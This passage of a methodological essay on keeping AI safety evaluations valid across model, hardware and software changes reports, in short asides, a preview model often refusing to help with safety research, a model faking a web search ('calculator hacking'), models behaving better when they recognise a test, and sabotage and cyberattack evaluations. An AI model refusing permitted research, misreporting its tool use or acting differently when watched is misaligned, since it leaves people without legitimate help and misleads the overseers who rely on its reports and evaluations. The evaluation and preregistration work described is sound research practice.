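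Even two machines that pass may give different answers to many individual requests. Xu and Chen tested the base version of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 799 general-knowledge questions, first using an RTX PRO 6000 and later an RTX 5090. The model gave a different answer to about a fifth of the questions the second time. Roughly 34 answers changed from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose only from 38.4% to 39.2%. Xu and Chen think a difference between the GPUs would fit this pattern, but they did not test that explanation. Another of the models they tested, run twice on the same type of GPU, gave the same answers to all 799 questions.

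Changing the hardware, number precision or serving software mostly adds noise to an average effect. These changes matter more if the team wants to know which requests the model complies with, or to study a small group of requests about chemistry. The team should therefore run each complete block on one machine and report both the share of labels that changed and the change in the average.

### Lower precision as a change of model

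A replacement GPU may have too little memory for the model. The weights of a model with 14 billion parameters take up about 28 GB in a 16-bit format but only about 7 GB in 4 bits. Quantization saves this memory by rounding each weight *w* to a multiple of a step size *s*:

stored weight = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

Quantizing to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each group of weights that shares a step size. Unlike a change of GPU, which affects how sums are rounded, quantization changes the weights. It changes them in the same way for every request, so there is no reason to expect its effects to average out. The team should treat the quantized version as a different model until a bridging run shows that the effect under study is the same.

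A preregistered study from August 2026 shows how such changes can go unnoticed. The researcher tested whether quantization affects behaviour that some people consider relevant to AI welfare, such as expressing distress or leaving an unpleasant conversation. The model was Qwen3-4B, in its 16-bit form and rounded to 8, 4 and 3 bits. In 154 scenarios, it could use a tool to end the conversation. In another 60, a user rejected its work six times in a row, and a judge model scored its frustration from 0 to 10. The model went through each scenario ten times at each precision.

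The plan excluded any version from the main claims if it predicted ordinary text much worse than the original or often produced broken answers, because a judge might mistake garbled text for distress. The 3-bit version failed this check.

Quantization produced no detectable change in the primary outcome, which was how often the model left a conversation out of aversion or refusal. However, the model's behaviour in individual scenarios changed more often than chance would explain, and these changes were concentrated at 4 bits. Frustration scores also rose and varied more between repeated runs. The researcher treats the frustration results as suggestive because they were secondary outcomes and the sample was too small to test them well. The 16-bit model also scored zero for frustration in 75.5% of runs, which left little room to detect a fall.

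The result for the primary outcome does not show that the versions are equivalent. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 12.7 percentage points in how often the model left, so it could have missed a shift of ten points. For this reason, a second study, which the researcher registered later that month, adds equivalence tests with a fixed margin.

The effect of quantization may also depend on the model. The researcher's plan cites a safety study of eight models in which seven were about as safe after quantization as before. Using 4-bit weights in the eighth, SmolLM3-3B, raised the attack success rate from 34.5% to 44.1%. A compliance team that had checked only one of the other seven might have wrongly assumed that 4-bit weights were harmless in general.

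### Changing the serving software

The researcher's second study also needed different software. The first had used vLLM to generate answers, but the second had to read the numbers inside the model as it processed text, which the researcher did with another program, the transformers library. Before collecting the main data, the researcher ran both programs on the same fixed text and set two requirements for comparing them:

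- Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, had to agree within 5%.
- They had to rank the same token first in at least 95% of positions.

All four versions of the model passed. The original test passage had only about 70 tokens, and a single mismatch would have changed the agreement by 1.4 percentage points, so the researcher added more text to make the measurement usable. An automatic job now repeats the check every week, which would help catch a later software update that changes the results.

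A check like this can reveal a serious loading error, such as the discarded output matrix in older versions of vLLM, but it doesn't show that two programs will write the same answers. If they agree on 95% of tokens and the mismatches are independent, the chance that they agree on all 100 tokens of an answer is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%

The researcher avoids this problem by generating all the conversations in vLLM and using the other program only to replay them. In the compliance experiment, the new program would have to generate the answers itself, so the team would also need to run the equivalence test on the effect of the safety paragraph.

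## Recording deviations and limiting the claims

Even a team that has planned for a lost model or machine will probably depart from its plan. In the compliance experiment, a library update might change the token limit, or the plan might not cover answers that stop halfway. The team records every departure in a deviation log, a file where it can add new entries but never edits old ones. It then has to decide how much of its registered claim it can still make.

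### What to write down

Medical researchers faced this problem when COVID-19 lockdowns interrupted many trials. The CONSERVE 2021 statement (Orkin and colleagues, 2021) asks them to explain the outside event, describe each important change with its consequences and a timeline, and state who planned, reviewed and approved it. If trial data influenced the change, they must say how, and whether the people who examined the data knew which treatment each patient had received. For psychologists, *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a table that puts the plan's original wording next to the deviation, with its reason, its timing and its likely effect on how readers should interpret the study.

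Both sets of advice suit AI experiments with little adaptation. Suppose a provider withdraws the judge model after it has scored 260 of the compliance experiment's 400 answers. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Decided on 3 March 2027 at 10:20 UTC; applied from 14:00 UTC |
| What changed | Plan: judge A scores every answer. Now: judge B scores all 400, including the 260 that judge A had scored |
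| Reason | The provider shut down judge A on 2 March |
| Who decided | The lead researcher; a colleague outside the project approved |
| Outputs seen | The lead researcher had read 15 answers without knowing their conditions. Nobody had calculated a compliance rate |
| Affected analyses | The main comparison. The daily model checks don't use a judge |
| Effect on the claim | Still confirmatory, but for compliance as judge B measures it. The team will publish judge A's 260 labels too |

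The team should fill in the last field straight away, while it can't yet tell which answer would suit it.

A deviation log is also more useful if it covers the analyses that went to plan. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, lists every registered analysis, with "none recorded" where nothing changed, so readers can tell an unchanged analysis from a forgotten one.

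In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), any deviation that the researchers fail to log voids the registered decision rules for that series of experiments. The researchers also disclose that one part of the study started with uncommitted changes in the code, probably a script for reading the results. Recording such changes is useful even if nobody can reconstruct them, because readers then know what they can't check.

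Anything that can alter the data needs a full entry, whatever the team calls it, because a label can hide a change that matters. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists a clarification of its coding rules separately from its deviations, although the clarification reached both coders after they had started and changed how they coded.

### What the decision-maker had seen

The date of a change matters mainly because it helps show what the person who made it could have known. Suppose the safety paragraph has no effect, and the team can either drop empty answers or count them as harmless. Each analysis has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. If the team picks one without knowing any results, the chance stays at 5%, even months after the last request. But it can rise to as much as 10% if the team runs both and reports the more impressive result, however soon it does this.

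Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sorted a deviation log by this principle. The study measures how often AI models recommend software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under an invented name. On 7 November 2026 Churilov registered a plan to check the names against the live package registries. The log has 20 entries:

| What Churilov knew | Entries | Example |
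|---|---|---|
| No results from the live registries | 13 | Correct import names of real packages no longer count as invented |
| Some live results, but none by group | 6 | Projects without files get their own category |
| The finished analysis | 1 | A safety check of a package that someone had registered under an invented name |

The live checks took two days, so readers would have learned little from calendar dates alone. But Churilov had collected the models' answers in April and had already published three versions of the analysis. The rule on import names removed 189 of the 1,394 mentions that earlier versions had counted as invented by Claude Haiku 4.5. This was the largest part of a correction that lowered the model's rate from 4.62% to 3.63%. The rule is sensible because the code was correct, but Churilov wrote it knowing the earlier rates.

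The study also asked whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, and the same 13 entries came before the results for that question. A change can therefore be made blind to the results of one analysis but not another, so the log needs a field for the affected analyses.

Outsiders also need a way to check the timing. *norregel* (2026), a test of what models know about numbers in Norwegian law, required its researcher to publish the list of models before any result. The researcher saved the list locally ten seconds before the first log with test items began, but published it only after finishing the runs and the analysis. The delay did no harm if the local time is right, but readers have to trust that time. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives both the time in the file and the time of first public appearance on GitHub for each amendment. The frozen plan for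 its second stage went online within a minute.

Xu and Chen also kept a contact log of who had read which material, because timestamps don't show this. The log records, for example, that the AI programming assistant Claude Code read 76 sample prompts before the main runs of their fourth study and that the lead author did not read them. It makes sense to log what AI assistants read, because one that has seen the results could suggest a change to a researcher who hasn't.

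Some changes are defensible even after the results are in. Returning to a registered rule, for example, gives researchers much less freedom than inventing a new one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims about compressed models, records for each amendment whether anyone had inspected results beforehand. One amendment changed the headline finding by restoring the uniform margin in the registration. The code had been using each source's largest reported difference as its margin, although no source had adopted it as one.

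### How five studies recorded their changes

*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) measured the overhead of making a coding agent write a formal specification and verify its code against it. Each amendment to the study plan had to contain its own predictions and be recorded before the first model call made under it. The table compares this approach with four others.

| Study | Form of the record | Main strength | Main gap |
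|---|---|---|---|
| Churilov | 20 entries sorted by what was known | Separates blind changes from informed ones | The times come from a private repository |
| *IatroBench* | Registered test next to the test as run | Readers can see which findings depend on a change | No dates, and no record of what had been seen |
| *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* | Failed prediction next to the changed threshold | The new analysis doesn't hide the failure | Few dates |
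| Xu and Chen, fourth study | 13 addenda, each marked if it bears on a result | Mistakes in earlier entries stay visible | Every deviation has the same consequence |
| Hickey | Dated amendments, each before its first model call | Predictions can't depend on the new data | No help with outputs that already exist |

The side-by-side format in *IatroBench* shows some large departures. The study compares what models tell doctors and patients about the same medical problem. Its registration excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores in its main evaluation come from a pilot. The p-value of 0.003 for its headline finding comes from a test across five models that was not in the plan. The registered plan was to test each model separately, and three of those five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing.

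The table also shows that the study did not carry out a planned check, which was to compare its main scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, with physicians and revise the scorer's prompt if agreement was too low. Only seven answers had scores from both. On a scale from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions, Opus gave them an average of 1.43, while the two physicians gave averages of 0.14 and 0.00. The physicians used a different rubric and seven answers are too few to show much, but the missing check is probably a bigger problem than the generic system prompt that has its own row in the table.

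*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* predicted that models would express low confidence less often after losing their tendency to refuse. It defined low confidence as 0.45 or less, but at most 0.2% of any model's answers fell in that range, so it reports the prediction as not confirmed. It then gives the result for a threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data. With that threshold, the share of Gemma's answers that were low-confidence rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction. If the paper had reported only the second threshold, readers would have seen a large effect without learning that the original prediction was not confirmed.

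Hickey's rule worked well when four of the five task descriptions turned out to lack a formal specification. Before Hickey edited any task, an amendment set the method for extracting the missing specifications, and this method exactly reproduced the one that already existed. The rule could not cover a later question about whether the agents' code was correct, because all the verdicts had been produced and Hickey had read many of them. Hickey therefore reports those results descriptively, without a statistical test.

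### From the type of change to the strongest claim

The next table gives the strongest claim a study can still usually make after each kind of change. In the first four rows, A is the registered model, B is its replacement, and the figures come from the compliance experiment. The last row uses Churilov's results for DeepSeek.

| Type of change | Strongest remaining claim | Overclaim | Correction |
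|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | Confirmatory, for B | "The paragraph reduces harmful compliance in A and B." | "The paragraph reduced harmful compliance in B by 12 points. The provider retired A before the first request, so the study did not test it." |
| With a passed bridging run | Confirmatory for A's complete requests; equivalence of the two effects within the margin | "A and B are equally safe." | "The paragraph reduced compliance by 12 points on A. On the bridging requests, its effects on A and B differed by less than three points." |
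| Confounded with a condition | A description of two different set-ups | "The paragraph halved harmful compliance." | "A complied with 12% of requests without the paragraph, and B complied with 6% with it. The study cannot separate the paragraph's effect from the change of model." |
| Noticed after the results, with no registered rule for it | The registered result, as an average over both versions; any new analysis is exploratory | "The paragraph reduced compliance on A by 12 points." | "The registered analysis covers both versions and gave 8.8 points. Leaving out B's 80 requests gave 12 points, but the team chose that analysis after seeing the results." |
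| At an unknown date | A claim about the service between the stated dates | "DeepSeek V3.2 invents 4.8% of the packages it mentions." | "From 22 to 28 April 2026, 4.8% of package mentions from `deepseek-chat` were invented. The alias may have served V3.2, V4 Flash or both." |

The fourth row assumes that both conditions ran side by side throughout. If they did not, the change may be confounded with a condition, and the third row applies. A team that had registered a substitution clause could apply it and keep a confirmatory claim about A.

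Not knowing the date of a model substitution is most harmful when a study runs its conditions one after another. Churilov discloses that responses from the same period carried the name `deepseek-v4-flash`, but the model is still labeled DeepSeek V3.2 in the results tables. The comparison with other companies' services is better supported than any claim about that particular version.

A fault in the harness can also affect one condition more than another. SaltBench's token counter left out the work that Gemini agents passed to sub-agents. It undercounted tokens far more for agents told to verify their code than for the others, so verification seemed to use fewer tokens than it did. Hickey corrected the published figures, and none of the clear differences changed direction. A team that can recalculate the affected numbers from saved records may not need to weaken its claim.

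The limits apply to individual results rather than to a whole paper. In five SaltBench runs, Gemini agents received web search results that the design should have blocked. Hickey kept the verdicts on those runs but excluded them from every comparison, and the rest of the study did not need this restriction.

### Too strict or too lenient

Lakens (2024) argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that a deviation is not bad in itself. He suggests judging it by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and on the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to expose a false claim. A deviation can improve one and reduce the other. If the compliance team fixes a parser bug after seeing its results, the corrected figure is more valid, but the test may be less severe because a team that dislikes its results will look harder for bugs.

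Xu and Chen's fourth study shows how a strict rule can demote results for a deviation that probably did no harm. The promised hashes of the exact prompts were missing at the first replication call, but the program saved each prompt and its hash just before sending it. Xu and Chen had also committed a hash of the list of selected harnesses before the first call, which left little room to change the prompts later.

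Xu and Chen first disclosed the difference as something that changed no rule. After they had read the results, a review by the AI coding tool Codex found that it was a deviation, and that under their plan any deviation made every claim descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the twelve claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria.

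Xu and Chen kept the confirmatory finding in their third study even though three addenda had changed the rules for when a search stopped or restarted. They don't know what the original code would have selected in those searches. Keeping the finding is defensible if each addendum came before the data it affected, but those changes could more easily have altered a result than the missing hashes could.

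Xu and Chen were still right to follow their rule, because a team that waives a strict rule after seeing its results could waive any rule. It would be better to register a more proportionate rule next time. If recording one deviation disqualifies a whole study, researchers also have a reason not to record it.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* had a similar lapse that did matter, because it settled its list of doubt words late. Gemma's use of doubt words fell by 0.95 per 100 words, as predicted, when the list contained only plain uncertainty words, but rose by 0.43 when the list also included words such as "although". The choice of list could therefore determine whether the prediction held, so the study was right to demote it to exploratory.

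Disclosing a deviation doesn't repair it. A team may state in an appendix that model B answered every request that included the safety paragraph, but it still can't claim in the abstract that the paragraph halved compliance. The pilot scores in *IatroBench* are a less extreme case. Because they are disclosed, readers can look for confirmation in fresh data, but the pilot is still not the new sample that the registration promised.

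For safety research, excusing a serious deviation is probably the worse error, because a developer may rely on the result when deciding whether a safeguard works. The team should therefore choose the weaker claim when it can't tell whether a deviation mattered. It can avoid needless demotions by registering a graded rule:

- If the deviation could not have changed any request, answer, label, exclusion or choice of analysis, the claim stands. For example, the abliteration study's plan gave a start date that fell on a Sunday, although the study used only Saturdays.
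- If it could have changed one of these, but a check against a registered criterion shows that the conclusion holds, the claim stands with a reference to the check. The abliteration study discarded one model's data because an old chat template had garbled the prompt. It had used those data to decide whether to add 40 more companies to its share-price task, so it applied the registered criterion again to the new data, which also met it.
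- If it could have changed one of these and there is no such check, the affected results become exploratory or descriptive.

Someone who has not seen the results should decide which case applies.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can save time by asking these questions in order, since a bad answer to an early one may settle the matter.

1. What does the main claim say, and which model version and dates does it cover? If the paper gives only an alias, the claim can cover only the service during those dates.
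2. Is there a plan with a date that someone outside the team can confirm? Without one, treat the results as exploratory.
3. Do the model, items, scoring and analysis in the paper match the plan? Compare them directly before reading the deviation log, because a difference missing from the log is more worrying than one the team recorded.
4. Did any change coincide with a change of condition? If so, ask for the missing combination of model and condition. If the team can't supply it, the claim about the intervention has to go.
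5. What had the person who decided on each change seen? "Before the analysis" is not enough if that person had already read the outputs or earlier results.
6. What result does the registered analysis give? The paper should report it even if the team has good reasons to prefer another.
7. Did the team check whether the change mattered, and did it set the margin before the check?
8. Would the conclusion survive the other reasonable choices, such as a different treatment of empty answers? If not, the abstract should say so.
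9. Is the wording of the title and abstract as limited as the wording in the deviation log? If it is stronger, ask the team to change the sentence, even if the appendix discloses everything.

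## What a result on one version says about another

Suppose the compliance team reports that the safety paragraph lowers harmful compliance by 12 points on Claude Fable 5.1. A year later, a company wants to use the paragraph with a newer Claude model. The result is still true of Fable 5.1, but the company needs to know how much of it applies to the newer model. The paragraph might have a smaller effect there. It might also work differently, for example by making harmful answers vaguer instead of increasing refusals.

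### The same audit a year later

Facchini's fairness audits tested how well a finding survives a change of version. In each test, a model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended a less prestigious university in one of the same three countries. One run of a model on one pitch took:

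2 genders × 6 origins × 3 names × 2 levels of university × 3 countries × 25 repeats = 5,400 calls

Facchini made four runs on 14 September 2025, six on 14 September 2026 and 36 over 18 and 19 October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The first of the three studies used a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, the only one of the four original models still available in the same way a year later. The table shows five of the nine effects Facchini measured, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

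| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name instead of White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university instead of US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university instead of US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini tested all nine effects together and found that the pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005). No single change was statistically significant under the stricter correction, which allows for nine tests and treats the 36 founder names, not the thousands of calls, as the sample. The study is therefore weak evidence about which effects changed, though it is good evidence that the pattern did. The October run gave much the same results as the September one, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the largest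 differences, although one repeat isn't enough to measure that variation well.

The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't explain the change. The missing served-model string from 2025 remains a weakness, and it's impossible to tell from the outputs whether version drift or product drift caused the change.

The first audit would still be of some use to a regulator who only wanted to know whether the bias towards elite universities had roughly persisted. Equivalence tests ruled out a change in that effect of 0.20 standard deviations or more, but could not rule out a change of 0.10.

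The second study compared each of the four original models with its successor:

| Original and successor | Elite effect, in standard deviations | Elite effect, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 and 0.34 | 12,966 and 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 and 0.41 | 32,141 and 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 and 0.77 | 31,421 and 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 and 0.51 | 24,084 and 19,691 |

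Taken together, the effects of the nine factors differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. Whether the elite effect grew or shrank can depend on the unit of measurement. With Mistral, the effect more than doubled in standard deviations, but the gap in euros did not grow. The successor's amounts varied much less overall, so a similar gap in euros equalled more standard deviations.

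DeepSeek's bias also changed form. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, but the gap in the share of founders who received anything rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

Facchini ran both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair. In the other three pairs, the successor was run a year after the original, so the differences may partly reflect changes in how the companies served their models. One of those three is the DeepSeek pair, which showed the only change in the elite effect that remained significant after correction across all the tests.

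The direction of the bias was much more stable. Elite founders did better in all 16 runs on the original pitch, with effects from 0.17 to 0.88. In the third study, with six pitches from different industries, the bias was clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini had recorded the predicted direction in a dated local file before this study but later changed the outcome measure and the correction. With the planned outcome, the count was 33 or 34, depending on how strict the test was.

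Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, but that the evidence for it applies to only one version and goes out of date. That theory took its present form only after the first two waves, so Studies 1 and 2 can't confirm it. Facchini also wanted a test case that was large and present in every model, and such a bias was already more likely to persist. A bias that many models learn from similar training data may well survive a new release. Harmful compliance depends more on each company's safety training, so its direction may be less stable.

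Two further results show how a team that compares one run from each of two dates could easily mistake instability for a lasting change. Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the served-model string stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run.

### Testing one version and releasing another

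The version that outside evaluators test before release may not be the one the public gets. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. One of the four models was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which they call Opus 4.5 Preview. They found no sabotage by any model, though Opus 4.5 Preview often refused to help with the research.

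Souly and colleagues used three versions of Opus 4.5 in the study. They designed some scenarios around the behaviour of an earlier checkpoint and ran the main tests on the snapshot. To compare how realistic the test scenarios looked to the models, they used the released Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues". They disclose the substitution in a note to the figure and expect the result to hold for the snapshot, because the two versions scored very similarly on related measures.

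That is a reasonable argument for a secondary measure of realism. It would be weaker for the main result, because two versions equally good at recognising a test might still behave differently. The study supports the claim that the snapshot did not sabotage research in these scenarios. To extend that claim to the released model, Anthropic would have to disclose what changed in between, or someone would have to rerun the scenarios. A summary can easily blur the snapshot and the released model. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* names the pre-release snapshot in its opening line but later describes the question as whether "Opus 4.5" would attempt sabotage.

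The released version of OpenAI's model o3 did differ from the preview tested earlier. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on visual puzzles, scored the preview in December 2024. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI confirmed that the versions were different when it released o3 in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse than the preview.

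ARC Prize added a dated notice to the top of the original post and tested the released model separately. Its *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* calls the December model "o3-preview" throughout, so readers can tell which model each score belongs to. A safety team can likewise give a pre-release version its own name in every table, even if the developer uses one name for both versions.

### Three of ten and six of ten

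UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that ends with control of a whole company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's first results. The first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

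The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would divide the successes at least this unevenly if the checkpoints were equally good. There were nine successes in twenty attempts. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall to the first checkpoint is:

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding the probabilities for three or fewer successes gives 0.185. An equally uneven result in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is 0.37. These counts alone therefore don't show that the checkpoints differ, nor that they are equal, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to 60 points.

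The first checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so the second would have needed 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need nearly 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint really was better. It was the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combines several cyber tests, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a "much stronger" April version. It helps to consider this evidence together with the ten attempts, since a small sample can't settle the matter either way.

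Before attributing any difference to the checkpoint, a reader should also check that both rounds used the same token limit, tools, prompts and version of the simulated network. The token limit is especially important because a higher one could raise the success rate of an unchanged model. In the chart that The Decoder reproduces, the newest models complete many more steps as their token use rises from 1 million towards 100 million. Even under identical conditions, the counts come from attacks on small, undefended networks that the attacker can already access.

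### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

A developer can try to predict how a new model will behave by giving it conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without information that identifies the users. Cut each one off after a user's message.
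2. Keep everything up to that point, called the prefix, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the scoring rules and count each kind of misbehaviour. Its rate in these replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same rules to real conversations and compare the rates.

The method resembles a bridging run that uses ordinary users' messages as test items, except that the prefix often contains the old model's replies, which the new model might never have written.

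Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used a method they had improved after the release.

The researchers first compared their method with using prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Where a rate had changed by at least half, their method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for those prompts. They then compared their forecasts with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. They had preregistered the prediction that their forecasts would be more accurate, and the results did not support it. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds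 of misbehaviour but no better on average.

Old rates were hard to beat as predictions because many had barely changed. The method is therefore most useful when behaviour shifts a lot, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real set-ups rather than a change in what users asked. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

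Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, they varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during those periods, so the models themselves may not have drifted. Even so, a rate measured one week may describe the same model poorly a month later.

Real conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so results from conventional tests may not apply to ordinary use.

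Outside researchers can't get OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. This beats guessing but isn't reliable enough to replace a direct test of the new model.

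The method also misses very rare failures. A sample of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The method is harder to apply to agents, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code, records of past tool responses and read-only network services, a third model could barely distinguish the imitation from real use.

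### Rules for reusing old evidence

Under some rules, evidence expires on a fixed date. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, so an employer can rely on one result for up to twelve months. The notice periods described earlier are all shorter than that, so an employer's audit may refer to a model that the provider has already withdrawn. The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems throughout their use, but Facchini reads it as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

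Other rules ask how much the model has changed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a test for whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code. The developer then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

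- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

If the new model passes, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk. This saves work on small updates, but the outcome depends on how the developer interprets "negligible". On a benchmark of 100 questions, two equally good models that each get about half right can differ by 14 points by chance. A developer could therefore dismiss a real gap of that size as chance, so it should use an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

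Company policies have set their own triggers for reassessing a model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered major changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if those changes made the earlier report inapplicable. Companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on a trigger has to check the version in force.

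A company that only rents a model can't observe the model's computing power or fine-tuning, so it needs triggers it can see. Facchini suggests a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. The compliance team could add a failed daily check and any change to its own harness.

Whatever the trigger, the team should compare each new version with the last one that received the full test. If it compares each version only with the one before, small changes can add up unnoticed. Five updates that each raise harmful compliance by two points would all fall within a three-point margin, but together would raise it by ten.

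### The case for rerunning old studies

A critic could object that pinning a model preserves a result only until people lose interest in it. Gringras and Salahshoor provide some support for this. They measured how far the models in published evaluations were behind the best model available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap in published evaluations grew by about four points a year.

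The typical gap may be smaller than that figure suggests. Few papers state when they tested their models, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers with an explicit date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, so the figure for the whole literature is uncertain.

A conclusion drawn from an old model can also still be correct. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies and don't claim that newer models would change the results. The wording of the abstracts is a more certain problem, since an estimated 52.5% drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Using an alias wouldn't solve the problem of old models or of overly general wording, and a pinned version at least gives the next team something to compare a new model with.

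The next-model protocol described earlier includes one such rerun, but a result that people rely on may need several. If the safety paragraph still works on four successive Claude models, a company has much better reason to use it on the fifth. If the effect shrinks each time, the trend may matter more than any single result.

The computing for a rerun often costs little, as in Lencevicius's $130 repeat, though long agent tasks can cost thousands of dollars. Staff time usually costs more. The old code may be incomplete or may not support the new model's settings, and someone has to read the transcripts and explain any unexpected result. Researchers also get little credit for repeating a study and finding nothing new, so useful reruns often never happen.

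A small rerun may miss an effect that has weakened. Suppose the team sends its 200 requests in both conditions to a new model. If compliance still falls from 30% to 18%, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect has halved, so that compliance falls only to 24%, the chance drops to about 27%. A result that isn't significant would then be weak evidence that the paragraph had stopped working.

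Published tests have another weakness, because a new model may have been trained on text about them. It might recognise a scenario and refuse for that reason, and the team would wrongly take the refusal as evidence of safety. New requests avoid this problem, but they may be easier or harder than the originals, which complicates comparison with the old model. The team can prepare by writing extra requests at the start, recording the old model's answers and keeping both private. It can give the new model the same requests later, even if the old one is no longer available.

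### Systems that learn after release

All these comparisons assume that a version stays fixed between updates. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, where that assumption fails because a model's weights change while people use it. A chatbot that stores notes about a user is different, because the notes can be deleted without changing the model. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the leading models.

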